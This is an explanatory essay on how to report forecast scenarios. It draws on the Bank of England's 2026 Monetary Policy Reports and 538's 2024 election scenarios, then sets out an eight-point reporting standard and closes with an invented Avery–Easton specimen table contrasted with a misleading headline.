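The Iran war then drove up energy prices, and the April issue of the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) presented three scenarios without designating any of them as central:

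| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil price per barrel: peak, then end of period | $108, $72 | $108, $81 | $130, $92 |
| Household spending | Falls more than usual | Usual response | Usual response |
| Further wage and price rises in reaction to the shock | None | Modest | Strong |
| Peak inflation | Just over 3.5% | Just over 3.5% | Over 6% |
| Inflation at the end of the period | 1.7% | 2.0% | About 2.5% |

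Scenarios A and B differ in all three assumptions, so readers can't tell how much of the gap in inflation comes from energy prices and how much from household spending.

The committee's nine members gave their views, but no numbers, in the minutes published with the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Summary, April 2026*. Andrew Bailey, the governor, put most weight on Scenario B, but with slightly weaker wage and price effects, and some on C. Dave Ramsden weighted A and B equally and did not completely rule out C. Catherine Mann expected stronger wage and price effects than those in the scenarios.

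Khaleej Times reported in *Bank of England holds rates, warns of inflation threat from Iran war* that Bailey thought Scenario B was the most likely outcome. This summary is reasonable, but it omits Bailey's adjustment and turns a preference among three scenarios into a forecast. The newspaper had to construct a baseline from the governor's remarks because the Bank didn't provide one.

Two months later, Alan Taylor, another member of the committee, defended the central forecast in *Central reservations* (Taylor, 2026). He argues that scenarios cannot provide a baseline probability distribution or replace a coherent view of where the economy is most likely to go. He also thinks critics treated the fan chart unfairly, because it helped readers remember that point forecasts are fragile, and its main faults lay in its central forecast and the way the committee tilted it. But he agrees with part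 of Bernanke's criticism and wants the central forecast to rely more on judgment and less on mechanical assumptions, which would make it look more like a scenario.

The July *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) brings back the central projection, with a milder and an adverse scenario beside it, and cautions that the three are "neither all-encompassing nor do they reflect the full distribution of risks." The November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) again has a central projection and two scenarios, and a table separates the assumptions that vary from those that all three share. It still includes fan charts, two and a half years after the review. Their width now depends only on past forecast errors, excluding those from the pandemic, and the committee no longer tilts them. An untilted fan is easier to interpret, but it can't show that the committee considers high inflation a greater risk than low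 inflation, as it did in July, so readers have to learn this from the text.

### Forecasts, projections and other labels

Epidemiologists distinguish forecasts, which predict what will happen, from projections, which predict what would happen under stated assumptions. In the United States, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts for the next few weeks, while the Scenario Modeling Hub collected longer-range projections. An outcome outside the stated uncertainty is evidence against a forecast, but a projection may miss only because its assumptions did not come true.

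By this convention, even the Bank's central forecast is a projection, because it depends on an assumed path for interest rates. Readers can't tell this from the label alone, since many people use "forecast" and "projection" interchangeably.

Morris uses a plainer label for the 2026 Senate tool, "not a live forecast", and says the tool is for exploring what historical fundamentals imply. Stating the purpose saves readers from guessing what the percentages mean, but without the disclaimer they might still quote them as odds.

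The most informative name for a scenario states its condition, such as "oil 30% more expensive." The Bank used letters in April, "milder" and "adverse" in July, and "weaker demand" and "adverse inflation" in November. Letters are neutral, but readers have to look up what they stand for. Whether a scenario is "adverse" depends on which outcome the reader cares about. In the November projections for the end of 2028, unemployment is lower in the adverse inflation scenario (5.3%) than in the weaker demand scenario (5.5%).

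### Two polling misses in October 2024

On 30 October 2024, 538 published two scenarios by Morris for the presidential election. Harris and Trump were less than four points apart in 538's polling averages in seven states. If the polling error of 2020 recurred, Trump would win all seven and finish with 312 electoral votes. If the polls instead overstated Trump's margin by four points in every state, Harris would win all seven and finish with 319. Together, the seven states had 93 electoral votes, enough to give either candidate a clear victory in a nearly even race.

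The electoral vote could be lopsided even though each candidate had about an even chance of winning. Morris explained that the model predicted a polling miss about as large as the one in 2020, with Trump beating the polls in half the simulations and Harris in the other half. The two scenarios' electoral vote totals made a lopsided result easier to imagine than a probability could, because readers easily take a forecast near 50–50 to mean a close result.

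Trump won all seven swing states and 312 electoral votes. Ben Recht and Leif Weatherby wrote afterward that 2024 was the year the forecasters "gave up" and that "Whatever happened, it was supposed to be razor thin." They had mistaken uncertainty about the winner for a prediction of a close result. The popular vote was close, with a margin of less than two points, but 538 had said that the electoral vote might not be close.

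The scenario's total of 312 matched the result because any polling miss large enough to tip all seven close states produces the same map. The polls missed by about two points, less than in 2020, so the scenario's condition did not come true and the 312 was not a successful prediction.

The two scenarios were not exact mirror images, because the errors of 2020 differed from state to state while the hypothetical error in Harris's favor was the same everywhere. A fixed error also produces a single map with no uncertainty. Suppose all seven states are tied in the polls, the national miss is four points, and each state's own error has a standard deviation of three points. The favored candidate then has a 91% chance of winning each state but only about a 52% chance of winning all seven (0.91⁷ ≈ 0.52). A forecaster who conditioned the model's draws on a four-point national miss could have reported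 the chance of a sweep instead of implying it was certain.

### Whether to give a probability

The strongest reason to publish a scenario's probability is that readers will otherwise supply their own. In April the Bank gave none, and news coverage focused on the weights its members had expressed in words. If Scenarios A and B were the only possibilities, Ramsden's equal weights would put expected inflation in the second quarter of 2027 at about 3.05%, halfway between 2.9% and 3.2%. Even a small chance of Scenario C would raise that figure, but nobody could calculate by how much without knowing what probability "do not completely rule out" meant.

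There are also arguments against publishing scenario probabilities. A committee may not agree on them, and three detailed scenarios do not cover every possibility, so their probabilities need not add up to 100%. A scenario that specifies an exact oil price path has a probability of practically zero, although paths close to it may be quite likely. Publishing that probability could make a useful scenario look irrelevant.

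Whether the forecaster can report a scenario's probability depends largely on how the scenario was produced. If the forecaster conditioned on an event, its probability can be estimated from the draws, and there is no good reason to withhold it. If the forecaster conditioned on an exact value, the report can give the probability of a result at least that extreme. If the forecaster replaced an input, the model does not provide a probability for the scenario, but the report can still state how often past projections or polls missed by that much. For an economic path, the divergence from the baseline serves a similar purpose. For an intervention, the forecaster can compare its size with that of past interventions, but should not present the comparison as the chance that somebody will carry it out.

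Probabilities should usually be rounded to whole percentages. In the Biden example from Gelman and colleagues, a change of 0.1 percentage points in the win probability corresponded to a change of less than 0.01 points in the vote share, which is far more precision than any forecaster has.

### How many scenarios to show

Bernanke thought that too many scenarios would confuse the public and obscure the Bank's message. He suggested that the committee start its own discussions with at least one alternative path for interest rates, one or two risks and, when useful, one change to a modeling assumption. It would then publish only the most informative scenarios. He also advised against publishing the same scenarios every time, since a scenario useful in one quarter may be irrelevant in the next.

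Publishing only a few scenarios gives the forecaster more influence over what readers notice. If the only published scenario is bad for one candidate, that candidate's supporters may reasonably ask why the opposite one is missing. Showing both is fairer, though experiments suggest that readers may focus on the one that matches the latest news. Keeping the set fixed lets readers follow the same scenario through a campaign and prevents the forecaster from quietly dropping one that has become embarrassing.

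Sometimes more scenarios make the result easier to understand. The epidemic hub's two-by-two sets showed the effect of changing one factor while holding the other fixed, which the Bank's three April scenarios could not do. For an election forecast, one condition and its opposite will usually be enough on the main page, with any others on a separate page.

### Levels or differences

The Bank's November report gives levels. The table adds the differences from the central projection in parentheses, for the fourth quarter of 2027:

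| | Central projection | Adverse inflation | Weaker demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 4.0% | 5.5% (+1.5) | 3.6% (−0.4) |
| Annual GDP growth | 1.0% | 0.8% (−0.2) | 0.3% (−0.7) |
| Unemployment | 5.0% | 5.1% (+0.1) | 5.3% (+0.3) |

The levels show that inflation is well above the 2% target in all three projections, so a reader who saw only the −0.4 might wrongly think that inflation was under control. The differences show what each scenario contributes. Without them, a reader might take the 3.6% to mean that weak demand causes high inflation, when in this scenario it lowers inflation by 0.4 points.

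The differences also depend on the Bank of England's assumption that interest rates follow the same market path in all three columns. In a separate section, the Bank calculates how policy might respond, and one of its illustrative rules puts interest rates 0.7 points higher on average in the adverse scenario than in the central projection. With that response, inflation would rise by less than the table shows.

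In a probabilistic forecast, differences from the baseline also tend to have less simulation error than a comparison of two separate runs. They allow a simple check as well, because the differences weighted by the probabilities of their conditions must add up to zero if the conditions cover every possibility without overlapping.

When the forecaster filters independent draws, the simulation error of a difference is easy to calculate. Let q be the probability of the condition, p₁ the candidate's chance of winning if the condition holds and p₀ the chance if it does not. The baseline is qp₁ + (1 − q)p₀, so the change from the baseline is

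p₁ − [qp₁ + (1 − q)p₀] = (1 − q)(p₁ − p₀).

With n₁ draws that meet the condition and n₀ that do not, its standard error is about

(1 − q)√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀).

This leaves out the small error in q. It also doesn't show whether the model's correlations are right, and they are often the larger source of error.

### Whether readers may set the inputs

Interactive tools let readers explore the states and assumptions that interest them, instead of those the forecaster chose. They also help readers understand how the model works. In Morris's tool, a reader can improve the national environment for one party and see seats change hands across the country, which a list of probabilities would not show.

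But the tool can also give a precise prediction for a nearly impossible scenario. If a reader shares a screenshot of the map without the label or the settings, others may mistake it for the forecaster's prediction. Readers can also keep adjusting the inputs until their preferred candidate wins.

Better design can reduce these problems. The baseline should stay visible beside the reader's version, and every shared image should include the settings and the words "reader's scenario." A tool that filters draws should show how probable the chosen combination is and omit percentages when too few draws remain. If readers can change inputs that have no probability distribution in the model, such as candidate effects, the tool can mark the range of values seen in past elections.

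### A reporting standard

These examples suggest eight things to publish with every scenario:

1. The baseline, before anything else. According to FiftyPlusOne's *How 50+1 designed our 2026 election forecast page*, readers first see a chart of ordinary simulations, each drawn as its own square, with a note that explains how to read one element. The detailed tables come further down. A scenario belongs below the chart too.
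2. The exact condition. "Loses the state," "loses by three points" and "the polls are off by three points" give different answers, and a polling error should specify whether it applies to the margin or to one candidate's share.
3. What the forecaster did: conditioned on an event, replaced an input or supposed an intervention. An intervention also needs its assumed cause.
4. What stayed fixed, such as the polls, the approval rating or the interest rate path.
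5. The change from the baseline, with its uncertainty. Simulation error is the minimum, and a second run with a different key assumption says more.
6. The probability of the condition or, if the model has none, a comparison with past experience.
7. The effective number of draws behind the scenario, which for reweighted draws may be much lower than the number in the file.
8. The date of the data and the version of the model. Morris gave the time of 538's polling averages to the minute. Without a date, readers can't tell a change of scenario from a change in the forecast.

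The first, second and sixth belong next to the number. The rest can go in a caption, as long as the caption stays with the table when somebody copies it.

### A specimen and a misleading version

In this invented forecast, Avery is running for president, and Easton is a closely contested state.

| | Baseline | If Avery loses Easton | If Avery wins Easton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avery's chance of winning the election | 58% | 22% | 73% |
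| Change from the baseline | – | −36 points | +15 points |
| Avery's expected national vote (95% interval) | 51.0% (47.1–54.9) | 49.4% (46.3–52.5) | 51.7% (48.3–55.1) |
| Probability of the condition | – | 30% | 70% |
| Independent draws | 20,000 | 6,000 | 14,000 |

*Our forecast is the baseline, from version 2.1 of the model with polls published by 1 October. The other columns condition on who wins Easton, by any margin, and leave the polls, the fundamentals and all the model's settings unchanged. A loss in Easton lowers Avery's chance by 36 points, with a simulation error of about 0.5 points, but by only 27 points if we make the state's link to the national vote a fifth weaker. These figures show what the result in Easton would tell us about the rest of the country, not what a campaign could gain by spending more money there.*

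The changes pass the check described above, since 0.30 × 36 and 0.70 × 15.4 are both about 10.8. The 27-point figure is the most informative part of the caption because it shows that a modest change in one assumption matters far more than simulation error, which readers might otherwise mistake for the whole uncertainty.

Now suppose that a website reports the same results as follows:

> Avery's chances crash to 22% as Easton slips away. Winning the state would more than triple them, to 73.4%, our model shows.

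Every number is correct, but the report is misleading. The forecast is still 58% and Avery is still a 70% favorite in Easton, so nothing has crashed or slipped away. The website leaves out the baseline and compares the worst column with the best, which makes a 15-point gain look like a tripling. "Winning the state would" suggests that the win causes the difference, but most of it comes from the national strength that usually accompanies a win in Easton. The decimal in 73.4% is within the simulation error, and "our model shows" hides how much the answer depends on an assumed correlation. The report has no date, so someone who finds it a week later may mistake the 22% for the latest forecast.
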